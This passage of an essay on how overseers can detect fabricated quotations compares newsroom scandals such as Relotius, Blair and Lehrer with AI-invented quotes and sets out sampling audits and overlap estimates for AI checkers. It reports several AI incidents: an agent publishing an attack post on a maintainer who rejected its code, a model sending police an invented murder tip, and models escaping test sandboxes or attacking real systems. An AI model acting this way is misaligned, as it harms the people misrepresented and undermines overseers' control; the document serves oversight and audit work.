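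Others saw the mistakes and didn't complain. Blair wrote that a wounded marine, James Klingel, kept thinking of his girlfriend in Ohio, but Klingel didn't have a girlfriend. The article also ended with a dramatic remark that Klingel couldn't remember making. His mother decided that the story "wasn't all that wrong". Michael and Martha Gardner had talked to Blair only by phone, yet he wrote as if he had spent a day in their home. They still sent the paper a letter thanking him.

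Complaints from the people who did object had no effect. Blair invented a quotation from an official in Kent State University's athletics department, and the official's boss made more than a dozen calls about the article. He spoke to Blair once, briefly, and nobody else called him back. A Virginia prosecutor, Robert Horan, held a news conference to call one of Blair's articles "dead wrong". He wouldn't say which parts were wrong because he didn't want to discuss evidence in public. The *Times* stood by the story, and Horan didn't bother to complain about the next one.

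A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that Blair's work was accurate. Many of his subjects expected errors from any newspaper. Language Log's *Jonah Lehrer, Bob Dylan, and journalistic unquotations* argues that journalists often put quotation marks around whatever version of a person's views suits the story. People who expect AI to make similar errors may not complain about a false quotation either.

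Fabricators can also try to keep the people they write about from reading the work. Claas Relotius did this by resisting translations of his articles. Someone in Fergus Falls, an American town he had misrepresented, still tweeted at *Der Spiegel*, but the magazine missed the tweet.

### Experts who didn't exist

Christopher Newton had worked for the Associated Press since 1994. On 8 September 2002 it ran his story about falling crime rates, which quoted two experts. After someone questioned the story, his editors couldn't establish that either expert existed, and they fired him eight days later, according to The Washington Times (2002). He had apparently also invented a research institute in Chicago, the "Institute for Crime and Punishment". Newton insisted that the interviews were real but couldn't provide any evidence.

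The agency then went through Newton's earlier work. Poynter (2002) reported that it found 40 stories quoting people it couldn't locate, most of whom he had described as academics or policy specialists. Invented people can't complain about their quotes. Workbench's *AP Reporter Fabricates 45 Sources*, a post on a personal blog, adds that he placed some of them at real institutions, including the University of Texas. The university could have objected, but only if somebody there had read the story and noticed that they didn't recognise the professor's name, which wouldn't be unusual at a university with thousands of staff.

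Newton's fabrications were easy to confirm once somebody checked, because he chose experts, and a real professor has publications and a staff page. Ordinary people leave fewer records. When Wired News reviewed articles by the freelancer Michelle Delio, it couldn't locate dozens of the people she quoted, and nearly all of them had common names and occupations, the Associated Press reported. *Newsday* couldn't find 109 people in Kevin Deutsch's crime reporting, according to iMediaEthics. Deutsch replied that people involved in drugs and crime may give false names.

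That could easily explain a few missing people. A journalist quoted by Poynter (2017) answered that it couldn't explain so many, since other crime reporters' work hadn't raised the same problem. An overseer can make the same comparison. If the city can't find 12 of 40 residents an AI agent quoted, it should try to find 40 its own staff quoted. If it can't find 11 of those either, the agent's 12 missing residents are little evidence of fabrication.

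### Bob Dylan's silence

Jonah Lehrer, a writer for *The New Yorker*, published *Imagine*, a book about creativity, in March 2012. Its first chapter, about Bob Dylan, contained false quotations. Neither Dylan, who is still alive, nor his manager exposed them.

Michael Moynihan, a journalist looking for something to write about Lehrer, bought the book and thought some of the quotations were fishy. He told Poynter (2012) that Dylan's fans have recorded practically everything he has said, so he was suspicious when he couldn't find the words in the obvious places. He asked Lehrer where seven of the quotations came from. CJR's *Lehrer resigns from The New Yorker* (2012) reports that three were fabricated and four were misquotations.

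Moynihan took three weeks to get an admission from Lehrer. Lehrer claimed that Dylan's manager, Jeff Rosen, had let him watch unreleased footage from a documentary. The excuse was clever because the missing words could then be real without appearing in any archive. But Moynihan contacted Rosen, and Lehrer confessed that he had never met or corresponded with Rosen, according to an extract from Moynihan's article in Poynter (2012). Lehrer resigned from the magazine.

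Moynihan guessed that Dylan didn't care. Famous people are misquoted so often that they could hardly pursue every case. But Rosen was willing to answer when somebody asked. The main reason to contact people instead of waiting for them to complain is that answering a question takes much less effort than finding an error and pursuing it.

### Who noticed the false quotations from AI

On 13 February 2026 the technology site *Ars Technica* published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of popular graph-drawing software. Shambaugh had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him had then appeared under the agent's name. The article attributed quotes to Shambaugh's own blog that he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he pointed this out and publicly asked for a correction. *Ars Technica* removed the article the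 same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The site's editor apologised two days later, and the site dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards.

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations because his blog blocks AI programs from reading it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reprints a different explanation from Edwards. He had been ill, and he tried an AI tool meant to extract exact quotations. It refused to process the post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and got a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. If so, giving the chatbot the correct text did not prevent a false quotation.

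Shambaugh was very well placed to object, because he had just written the real post, was following the news coverage of it, and had a blog that other journalists were reading.

Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and run the Irish arm of its owner, Mediahuis, and he wrote a newsletter about journalism. In early 2026 a freelancer, Menno van den Bos, read his piece on a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The piece quoted eight commentators, but van den Bos couldn't find the quotations anywhere. He contacted the magazine and went through the rest of the newsletter. He found false or untraceable quotations in 15 of 53 posts.

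*NRC* published the findings in March. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements. Vandermeersch admitted relying on AI summaries, and Mediahuis suspended him. He had noticed false quotations in two articles months earlier and hadn't corrected them. *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (The Irish Times, 2026) notes that some of the posts had also run in Irish newspapers whose editors had recently reported to him.

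Two earlier cases went much the same way as Vandermeersch's. In Wyoming in 2024, Aaron Pelczar of the *Cody Enterprise* used AI to write stories with invented quotations, including remarks attributed to the state's governor in two of the stories. Fortune (2024) reported that the governor's staff learned of these remarks only when a rival reporter, CJ Baker, phoned them. In 2025 a Toronto editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, became suspicious of a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee and contacted people quoted in her published articles, who denied speaking to her.

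| Case | Who noticed | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| *Cody Enterprise*, 2024 | A rival reporter | The governor's office and other agencies |
| Victoria Goldiee, 2025 | An editor considering her pitch | People quoted in her earlier articles |
| *Ars Technica*, February 2026 | The person quoted | *Ars Technica*'s editor |
| Peter Vandermeersch, March 2026 | A freelance journalist | Seven of the people quoted |

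In three of the four cases, the people quoted were excellent witnesses but hadn't reported a problem. Four cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, and journalists may be more likely to write about discoveries made by other journalists.

### Whether accountability is "largely illusory"

Emily Bell, who studies digital journalism at Columbia University, was one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted. According to The Irish Times, *NRC* asked her whether this remark was hers: "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot," she replied.

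Bell writes in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) that she spent many minutes trying to find an occasion when she might have said the quotation attributed to her. Someone who gives a lot of talks can't remember every sentence. Hallam would have an easier job, because she only needs to remember whether anyone interviewed her about the library trial.

Bell writes that journalists have always attributed opinions to people who don't hold them. In her view, journalists could once be held accountable for this, though unevenly, but that possibility is now "largely illusory."

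The cases in the table seem to contradict her. Each came to light, and *Ars Technica* and Mediahuis acted against senior journalists. *The New York Times* also corrected a quotation falsely attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, after learning that an AI tool had presented a summary of his views as his words. But the correction took more than two weeks, even though Poilievre was one of the best-known politicians in Canada.

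We also know about these cases only because somebody discovered them. Vandermeersch's newsletter is more informative because van den Bos checked all of it, including posts nobody had complained about. The newsletter was public, and it quoted journalists and media scholars, who are more likely than most people to see what others write about them. Yet dozens of false quotations stayed online until one freelancer looked for them. If objections failed to expose those quotations, they will probably fail more often when the person quoted is a nurse or a shopkeeper and the website is obscure.

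A person who does object may also get only part of an answer. The Dutch edition of *Harper's Bazaar* misdescribed a novel by Thomas Heerma van Voss. When he asked ChatGPT about the book, he got a similar description. The magazine corrected the article but didn't answer his question about AI. According to Tobitt, it admitted using AI only after the Dutch news organisation NOS asked.

Bell is too pessimistic about prominent publications, which correct false quotations and punish the writers responsible when someone produces proof. She may well be right about the rest of the web.

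### Reports the quoted person never sees

These articles were all public, but most reports by AI agents go to one person or a small team. Hallam would never read the library report unless somebody sent it to her. The official who commissioned it might close her reading room in the evenings, partly because of something she supposedly told the agent, and she might not learn why.

The same secrecy can make a false quotation more harmful. Suppose a company asks an agent to look into a job applicant, and the agent invents a critical remark by a former manager. The applicant doesn't get the job, the manager never learns of the remark, and neither has any reason to contact the company.

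An overseer has to replace the missing readers. Craig Silverman, who wrote about media errors, proposed a suitable check in Poynter (2012) after a summer of journalism scandals. An editor would contact some of a story's sources to verify their quotations, ideally before publication. Silverman expected this to deter reporters from fabricating as well as catch those who did. The check may not deter an AI agent, so it would mainly help by revealing errors.

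### How to contact a random sample

A program can already compare quotations from documents with the original text, so the calls should concentrate on things people supposedly said in interviews, meetings or phone calls. For each call, the overseer should:

1. Choose the quotation at random, and count any extra calls about damaging quotations separately, since those quotations may be more or less reliable than the others.
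2. Find the person through their employer or another independent route. When editors of *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, challenged several writers they suspected of using AI, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for their interviewees.
3. Ask an open question before reading out the words. "Did anyone interview you about the late opening?" gives Hallam less encouragement to agree than "Is this what you said?"
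4. Read the exact quotation with its supposed date and place, which would have spared Bell much of her search.
5. Record whether the person confirmed it, denied it, couldn't remember or didn't reply, or whether no such person could be found.

Suppose an agent's reports contain 600 such quotations in a year, 30 of them invented, and the overseer checks 60 with the people quoted. If each check takes 20 minutes, the work takes 20 hours and costs about $1,000 at $50 an hour, which Cross gives as a starting rate for fact-checkers. If everyone replies, the overseer has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one invented quotation. If only half reply, the chance falls to 79 percent, provided the people whose quotations were invented are as likely to reply as the others.

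A typical sample of 60 would contain three of the invented quotations. The overseer would learn that the agent has a problem, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent. The other 27 invented quotations would still be in the reports.

People who don't reply need extra attention, because an invented person never replies. If 30 people confirm their quotations and 30 are silent, reporting that every quotation checked was genuine would be a mistake. The overseer should at least check whether the silent people exist, perhaps in a staff directory.

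Calling the people quoted before release can stop a false quotation from influencing a decision, but it causes delay, and people may try to soften things they really said. Calling them afterwards is enough to measure how reliable an agent is. Software could email the questions for almost nothing, but answering still takes people's time. If thousands of organisations did this, busy people would probably ignore the messages.

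### What the calls miss

Some fake sources do reply. At least 30 articles quoted a "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist, in outlets including *Forbes* and *Glamour*. Tobitt reports that a service that connects journalists with experts removed her profile in September 2026 after her details proved false. Whoever sent out her comments would presumably have confirmed them if asked. The *USA Today* reporter Jack Kelley, during his employer's investigation, wrote scripts for associates who would pretend to be his sources. Asking the supposed employer or professional body about a person is therefore safer than relying on the person's own reply.

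Real people can also give wrong answers. Someone who regrets a remark may deny it, and only a recording or another witness could settle the matter. Others will accept words they never said, as the Klingels nearly did, because the quotation is close to what they think. A caller can do little about this except ask the open question first.

Calls also can't catch an invented measurement or reference unless the person called happens to know it's false. The overseer can improve the chances of catching one by sending the whole paragraph, if it isn't confidential. Hallam manages the Northgate branch, so if she read the sentence before her quotation, she would probably notice that visits to her library hadn't risen by anything like 12.4 percent.

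## Acting on a warning and rechecking earlier work

If Ruth Hallam tells the city that she never gave an interview, somebody there has to decide how to respond. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* received three clear warnings about its reporter Claas Relotius between 2015 and 2018. Nobody investigated the first two, and his editors took almost four weeks to accept the third.

### How Relotius steered his checkers and readers

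Relotius wrote for *Der Spiegel* as a freelancer from 2014 and joined its staff in 2017. He wrote or contributed to about 60 articles, many of them long, vivid stories for the Society department, and won around 40 prizes. After he confessed in December 2018, the magazine appointed a commission of two of its own journalists and one outsider. The commission's final report is *Der Fall Relotius* (Der Spiegel, 2019).

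*Der Spiegel* had about 50 fact-checkers, most of whom checked articles in their own field, but the Society department had one man who checked its articles on every subject. Relotius steered checkers towards trivial points. He would ask them to look again at a detail he felt unsure of, and tell them not to bother with another because he had it from the local police. When nobody could verify a claim, he said he had seen it himself or read it in files on the spot. The department's checker also missed many ordinary errors, and colleagues noticed that he returned manuscripts with unusually few corrections.

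Relotius also forged evidence. According to CJR's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019), he registered email addresses and Facebook accounts in the names of invented sources, and editors believed him when he said he had lost his notes or recordings. Phoning the people in his articles would have exposed many of the inventions, but the magazine's checking procedure didn't include such calls.

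Relotius was just as good at allaying readers' doubts. In July 2018 a woman who knew a lot about the death penalty emailed him about his article on an American who travels to watch executions. She suspected he had made it up, and she marked the passages she doubted. He replied the next day, thanked her for her close reading and said he still had more questions than answers himself. She believed him, partly because he worked for *Der Spiegel*. She had emailed only Relotius, so nobody else at the magazine knew of her suspicions.

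He also fought to keep a letter criticizing another article off the letters page, and he avoided recording an interview about how he had reported a third article. He tried to influence whether at least six of his articles, including the one about Fergus Falls, appeared online or in English.

### Warnings from a reader and a television team

On 11 November 2015 a reader emailed the chief editors about a short article by Relotius on Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase in her home for years. The reader had found several errors with a simple web search. The worst was the claim that the shell was still live when Rawlins called the police. Relotius had emailed and phoned her, but he seems to have copied many of his details, including the claim about the live shell, from British newspapers.

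Secretaries forwarded the email to the editor in chief, Klaus Brinkbäumer, and to Matthias Geyer, who ran the Society department. Nobody answered the reader or asked the fact-checkers to look into it. Brinkbäumer recalled asking Geyer's department to reply but never found out whether it had. Geyer couldn't remember the email.

In April 2017 a team from the magazine's television company went to Iraq to film one of the two boys in Relotius's article "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"). Relotius had described them as brothers whom Islamic State had trained as suicide bombers. The team found the boy he called Nadim, but his name was Mahmud, he was in a different prison, and the other boy was apparently not his brother. A senior television journalist was sure he had mentioned this in passing to one of the heads of the Society department, but all the heads said they knew nothing about it.

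When Relotius heard of it, he came to the editing room, explained the discrepancies at length, and persuaded the filmmaker to change the boy's name to Nadim. The television journalists didn't investigate further, partly because they assumed the fact-checkers had verified the article. Janet Cooke's editors at *The Washington Post* had relied on one another in much the same way.

### Moreno's evidence and the forged email

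In November 2018 Juan Moreno, a freelancer, wrote an article with Relotius about migrants heading for the United States and a militia waiting for them in Arizona. Moreno covered the migrants, and he was surprised that Relotius had got access to the militia so quickly, because a well-known photographer had tried for 20 years and failed. Then Moreno saw the pictures chosen for the article. The man Relotius called Chris Jaeger had appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof.

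Moreno emailed what he had found to the fact-checker and asked him to keep it confidential. The checker phoned the next day and said he was responsible only for ordinary verification and otherwise had to believe the author. The article came out in the digital edition a day later.

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Moreno tells Geyer by phone that Relotius's part of the article is false |
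| 18 November | Moreno emails Geyer his evidence |
| 19 November | Relotius receives Moreno's email and a request for a written reply |
| 30 November | A cover story with invented passages by Relotius appears |
| 30 November and 4 December | Moreno films two men from the militia article, who say they never met Relotius |
| 9 December | Relotius watches the videos and answers with a forged email |
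| 13 December | The magazine opens his email account, and he confesses |

Geyer told Moreno on the phone that Moreno was about to destroy either a colleague or himself. Moreno thought he had just lost his job. He told The Local (*‘I’m no Mother Teresa’*) that the editors thought he might be jealous. He kept going partly because he expected that, if the truth about the article he had written with the colleague came out later, people would assume he had kept quiet to protect his job.

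Der Spiegel's commission concluded that Moreno's email of 18 November was clear enough to act on. Someone could have contacted Maloof through his Instagram profile or phoned the photographer who took his picture. Instead, the editors asked only Relotius, and Moreno didn't see his answers for three weeks.

Relotius wrote the opening, the ending and a passage in the middle of the 30 November cover story on climate change. He had supposedly reported them from the Pacific nation of Kiribati, where he had never been. Geyer already thought Relotius might be a fraud, but he did not stop the story or cut the passages. He later said that Moreno's accusations had concerned only the militia article. The two people then running the magazine could have stopped the story, but nobody had told them about the accusations.

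Moreno's videos should have ended the matter. In them, Tim Foley, one of the militiamen, spent 29 minutes rebutting the article, and Maloof held up his hands to show that he didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described. Relotius responded with an email from Foley's wife, which he had altered so that it seemed to confirm he had met her husband. In the original, she had asked how he could write about the militia without having been there.

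Ullrich Fichtner, who was about to become a chief editor, thought the email cast doubt on the videos. He told the commission that he had a colleague with a clean record on one side and two dubious militiamen on the other, and he couldn't know what anyone had said to them before the camera started. His doubt was a fair reason not to conclude from the videos alone that Relotius had fabricated, but it should also have prompted a call to Foley's wife that day.

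Moreno had to show Fichtner how weak the email evidence was. A friend of Moreno's created an email address one digit different from a supposed militiaman's and used it to tell the newsroom that everything Relotius said was true and that the militia had killed three Mexicans that day. Moreno also suggested searching Relotius's account for the original of the wife's email. When the magazine did, it found the forgery within hours.

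### What to do with the next warning

The commission recommended an independent ombuds office where staff and readers could take complaints that nobody else would hear. It also wanted department heads or fact-checkers, rather than the article's author, to examine reports of errors. Both changes would have helped the reader in 2015 and the woman who wrote about the death penalty.

A similar procedure would work for an AI agent. Suppose Hallam writes to the city about the invented quotation attributed to her. The official should record the complaint, tell her who will deal with it, and pass it to someone who neither built the agent nor chose it. Fichtner and Geyer were poor judges of Relotius because they had backed him for years.

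That person should first copy the agent's logs and files so that nobody can alter them. Then they should look for evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the city's phone records. They should ask the agent where the quotation came from only after that. The answer may point to a file that explains the quotation, but an agent can produce a plausible excuse as easily as it produced the quotation. A human author has a stronger claim to be heard early, since an accusation can ruin a career, but an editor can hear the author out without first handing over all the evidence.

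Meanwhile the city should withhold the report and any other report by the same agent that relies on unconfirmed interviews. At *Der Spiegel* this would have meant cutting three passages from one cover story. Editors may hesitate to hold a colleague's work because it looks like they have judged the colleague guilty, but that concern shouldn't stop the city from withholding an agent's reports.

Only some warnings justify stopping work. If a program flags 16 percent of sound reports, stopping for every flag would interrupt work constantly, so a person should take a quick look instead. When a named person denies having said what a report attributes to them, that is much stronger evidence of fabrication.

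### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page had a form for tips about the killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the model's message, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description". The page did not describe the killer.

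The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. That prevented harm, but it also meant nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to complain.

Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, and published an account two days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of those 81 days, although the evidence had been in its logs since the first night.

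Once Anthropic knew, it acted more broadly than *Der Spiegel* had, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also checked their own records, found the submission in the website's files, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it.

Outsiders can check less about the other incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several, including some on government websites, without naming the organisations involved. It gives good reasons for this. Some organisations asked not to be named, and the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. But readers have to rely on the company's account of its own product.

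### How many old reports to recheck

After finding one fabrication, an overseer needs to know whether there are others. Rechecking the author's earlier work is called a look-back audit, and it can start with a random sample of that work.

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's reports contain an invention. The chance that one randomly chosen report is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad report, the overseer needs that second number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

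*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Share of reports with an invention | Reports to check for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

For low rates, the answer is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

Checking a few articles at random is therefore an easy way to catch a prolific fabricator. *The New York Times* found problems in at least 36 of the 73 articles by Jayson Blair that it reviewed, so five chosen at random would have included at least one of those 36 about 97 percent of the time. Peter Vandermeersch had false or untraceable quotations in 15 of 53 posts, so five chosen at random would have included at least one of those 15 about 83 percent of the time. An editor could have checked five articles in a few days, long before anyone had proof.

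Occasional fabricators are much harder to catch. In January 2019 the magazine of another German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, discovered before publication that an author had invented a story. *Der Spiegel* had published 43 texts by the same man, so it rechecked them and found two serious falsifications. In one, he had reused a 1958 *Der Spiegel* article about football at sea and changed the Swedish ships to Norwegian ones. In the other, he claimed to have walked a lost girl home on a fine summer's day, but he had already published the same story elsewhere, set in December, with the girl in a down jacket.

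A random check of five texts would have had only a 22 percent chance of including at least one of those two. A 95 percent chance would have required checking 33 of the 43, and at that point it's simpler to check them all. The formula gives 63, more texts than he wrote, because it assumes a very large collection. In a small one, each clean text the checker rules out makes the next more likely to be bad.

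The formula also assumes that the checker catches every fabrication. If it catches only three quarters of them, a true rate of 10 percent looks like 7.5 percent, and the overseer needs to check 39 reports instead of 29.

After finding a bad report, an overseer can often do better by sampling from the reports most like it. Suppose an agent has written 200 reports, 20 of which quote interviews, and ten of those 20 contain an invented quotation. Five reports drawn at random from all 200 would include a bad one 23 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for five drawn from the 20 with interviews. The overseer should still check a few of the other reports, in case the fault isn't limited to interviews.

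Checking only a sample leaves most of the bad reports in place, so *Der Spiegel* went through all of Relotius's articles. CJR's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019) reports that the magazine re-reported some from scratch and spot-checked others, and had finished 49 by late April, four months after the scandal broke. It did this without help from Relotius, whose lawyer said he was in no condition to answer questions. Two later requests got no reply.

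Programs can recheck much of an agent's old work faster than that, but someone also has to find out who relied on each bad report. If the city has already changed Northgate's opening hours because of Hallam's supposed remark, correcting the file won't be enough.

An audit should include work done elsewhere if possible. In 2014 a reader of the Swiss magazine *NZZ Folio* noticed inconsistencies in an article by Relotius about a Finnish hairdresser. The magazine printed a correction and stopped working with him. Anyone at *Der Spiegel* could have found this online before hiring him.

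### When one model works in thousands of places

Relotius could write about a dozen articles a year, but one version of an AI model may write millions of reports for thousands of organisations. A fault in that version can appear in all of those reports.

A single organisation may see too few fabrications to notice a pattern. Suppose a model invents a source in one report out of 10,000. A city that has received 200 reports has a 2 percent chance of having received a bad one, and would probably treat it as a one-off. A million reports would include about a hundred bad ones. Only someone who collects warnings from many users can see the pattern, and at present that is mostly the developer. An overseer should send confirmed fabrications to the developer, with the model version and the instructions the agent received, and ask whether others have reported the same thing.

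Developers can also search far more records than any newspaper could. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic learned that some of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from the internet. Its first review covered more than 141,000 test records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a much wider search, which identified four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by one outside company.

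Random sampling would have been impractical here. If ten of 481 million transcripts were bad, a sample would need about 125 million transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of including a bad one. To find very rare faults, a program has to read every transcript.

But the program finds only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over recent test transcripts to find cases where a model had broken out of its closed test environment. That search would probably have missed the tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model filled in a form on a page it was supposed to visit, without breaking out of anything. After each new kind of incident, someone has to write a new search and run it over the old logs, which is possible only if the logs still exist.

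An overseer can also put an AI agent back in the same situation, which no editor could do with Relotius. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real system. Anthropic edited the text to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still attacked. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could study it. The city could give its agent the library task 50 times, each time with no interview on file. If the agent invents a quotation in 12 of the runs, the one Hallam complained about was not a one-off. The city could then change the instructions, run the task another 50 times and see whether the number falls.

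When the developer releases a new version of the model, the audit has to start again.

### Who answers for an agent's inventions

*Der Spiegel*'s commission hoped to deter fabricators as well as catch them. It proposed that a program pick a page number at random every week, and that fact-checkers ask the author of the article on that page for notes, photographs, recordings and the contact details of everyone in it. If the magazine ran 50 articles a week, an author of 60 articles would have a 70 percent chance of facing this at least once. The commission thought someone like Relotius would realise that he would be checked sooner or later.

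It also proposed leaving one random article a week unchecked, because some colleagues suspected that writers had become lazy and relied on the checkers to fix their mistakes.

An agent has no career to lose, so a small chance of being caught later gives it no obvious reason to be careful. Telling it that someone will check every quotation might still change what it writes. An overseer can test this by adding this warning to half of the agent's tasks and comparing the results. Developers can also train a model to fabricate less, and Anthropic said after the Philadelphia incident that it was changing its training. But an overseer shouldn't assume that the training has worked.

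Penalties can still influence the people who use the agent, and courts have tried this with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a man sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and another, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without checking it. The airline's lawyers couldn't find several of the court decisions it cited, because ChatGPT had invented them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also invented.

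Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He indicated that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline's lawyers first raised it. Like *Der Spiegel*'s editors, the two lawyers had responded to a warning by asking the source of the falsehood about it and accepting the answer.

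Lawyers have kept filing invented citations. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco concluded that fines and embarrassment weren't deterring them. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar. Two of them hadn't used ChatGPT themselves but were responsible for the filings. The continuing cases show that modest fines are not enough to make every lawyer look up a citation. Fines may still have some effect, because many more lawyers now use AI and there might have been even more invented citations without them.

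Courts are also unusually good places to catch such errors, because the other side's lawyers want to find mistakes, court decisions are easy to look up, and a judge can punish whoever signed the document. The library report has none of these advantages, but the city can at least require a named official to sign each report and confirm which checks were done. This is fair only if the official has time to read the reports and confirm the checks. Someone who must sign 40 reports a day will sign them unread and then take the blame for a system someone else designed.

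Managers can be held responsible too. The commission found no evidence that anyone at *Der Spiegel* had known of the fraud, but the fact-checker for the Society department left, and Fichtner and Geyer didn't get the senior posts they had been promised. Hallam's complaint is more likely to get an answer if the head of a city department knows that ignoring it could mean losing a promotion.

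## How much several checks catch together

Every check described so far misses some fabrications, so an overseer will probably want to run more than one. How much an extra check adds depends on how many fabrications it catches that the others missed.

### Two checks that each catch 60 percent

Suppose a city's AI agents make 10,000 claims in a month, and 200 of them are fabrications. Check A catches 60 percent of the fabrications, or 120, and misses 80. Check B also catches 60 percent of the 200. If the checks are independent, B catches 60 percent of the 80 that A missed, or 48, and 32 get past both.

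But suppose B tends to catch the same fabrications as A. It still catches 120 in total, but only 20 percent of the 80 that A missed. That is 16, so 64 get past both checks.

| Who catches the fabrication | Independent checks | Checks with similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 104 |
| Only A | 48 | 16 |
| Only B | 48 | 16 |
| Neither | 32 | 64 |

A catch rate of 60 percent is realistic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a program that uses AI to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The program found 60 percent of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted.

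False alarms matter too. If A wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,800 sound claims, it flags 490 of them along with the 120 fabrications, so only about one in five of its flags is right. If B has the same false alarm rate and is independent of A, A and B jointly flag 72 fabrications and only about 25 sound claims, so about three-quarters of their joint flags are right. But if B repeats 60 percent of A's false alarms, they jointly flag 294 sound claims and 104 fabrications, and only about a quarter of these flags are right.

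Agreement between AI checkers can therefore be very weak evidence that they are right. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for flaws in software, more than 80 agents all agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real.

### Estimating what both checks missed

A real overseer doesn't know that there are 200 fabrications. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, recounts a way to estimate such a number that the mathematician George Pólya suggested in 1975. Suppose Anna finds *a* errors in a text, Ben finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same. Ben has found a share *c*/*a* of Anna's errors. If the two read independently, he has probably found about the same share of all the errors, so the total is roughly

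*a* × *b* ÷ *c*.

The independent checks in the example give an estimate of 120 × 120 ÷ 72 = 200 fabrications, which is correct. The checks with similar blind spots give 120 × 120 ÷ 104, or about 138. Together, these checks found 136 different fabrications, so the overseer would conclude that only two or three remain, when there are 64.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows the same problem. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. A new session of the same model found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. From these counts, Pólya's formula gives an estimated total of about 102 errors. The reviewers found 85 between them, so by this estimate they missed about 17, but they actually missed 65.

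Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease appear in neither of two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* states that the estimate is too low if a case in one register is more likely to be in the other, and that testing for this requires at least one more source. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* states that every case should also have the same chance of being in a given register.

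Fabrications rarely meet that last condition. Almost any checker can catch a reference to a journal that doesn't exist, while an invented remark from a private conversation is hard for all of them to catch. So even checkers with nothing else in common will catch more of the same fabrications than chance predicts. An overseer should usually treat the estimate as a minimum and count only flags that a person has confirmed.

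### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

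Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together.

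A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average correlation *r*, it is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

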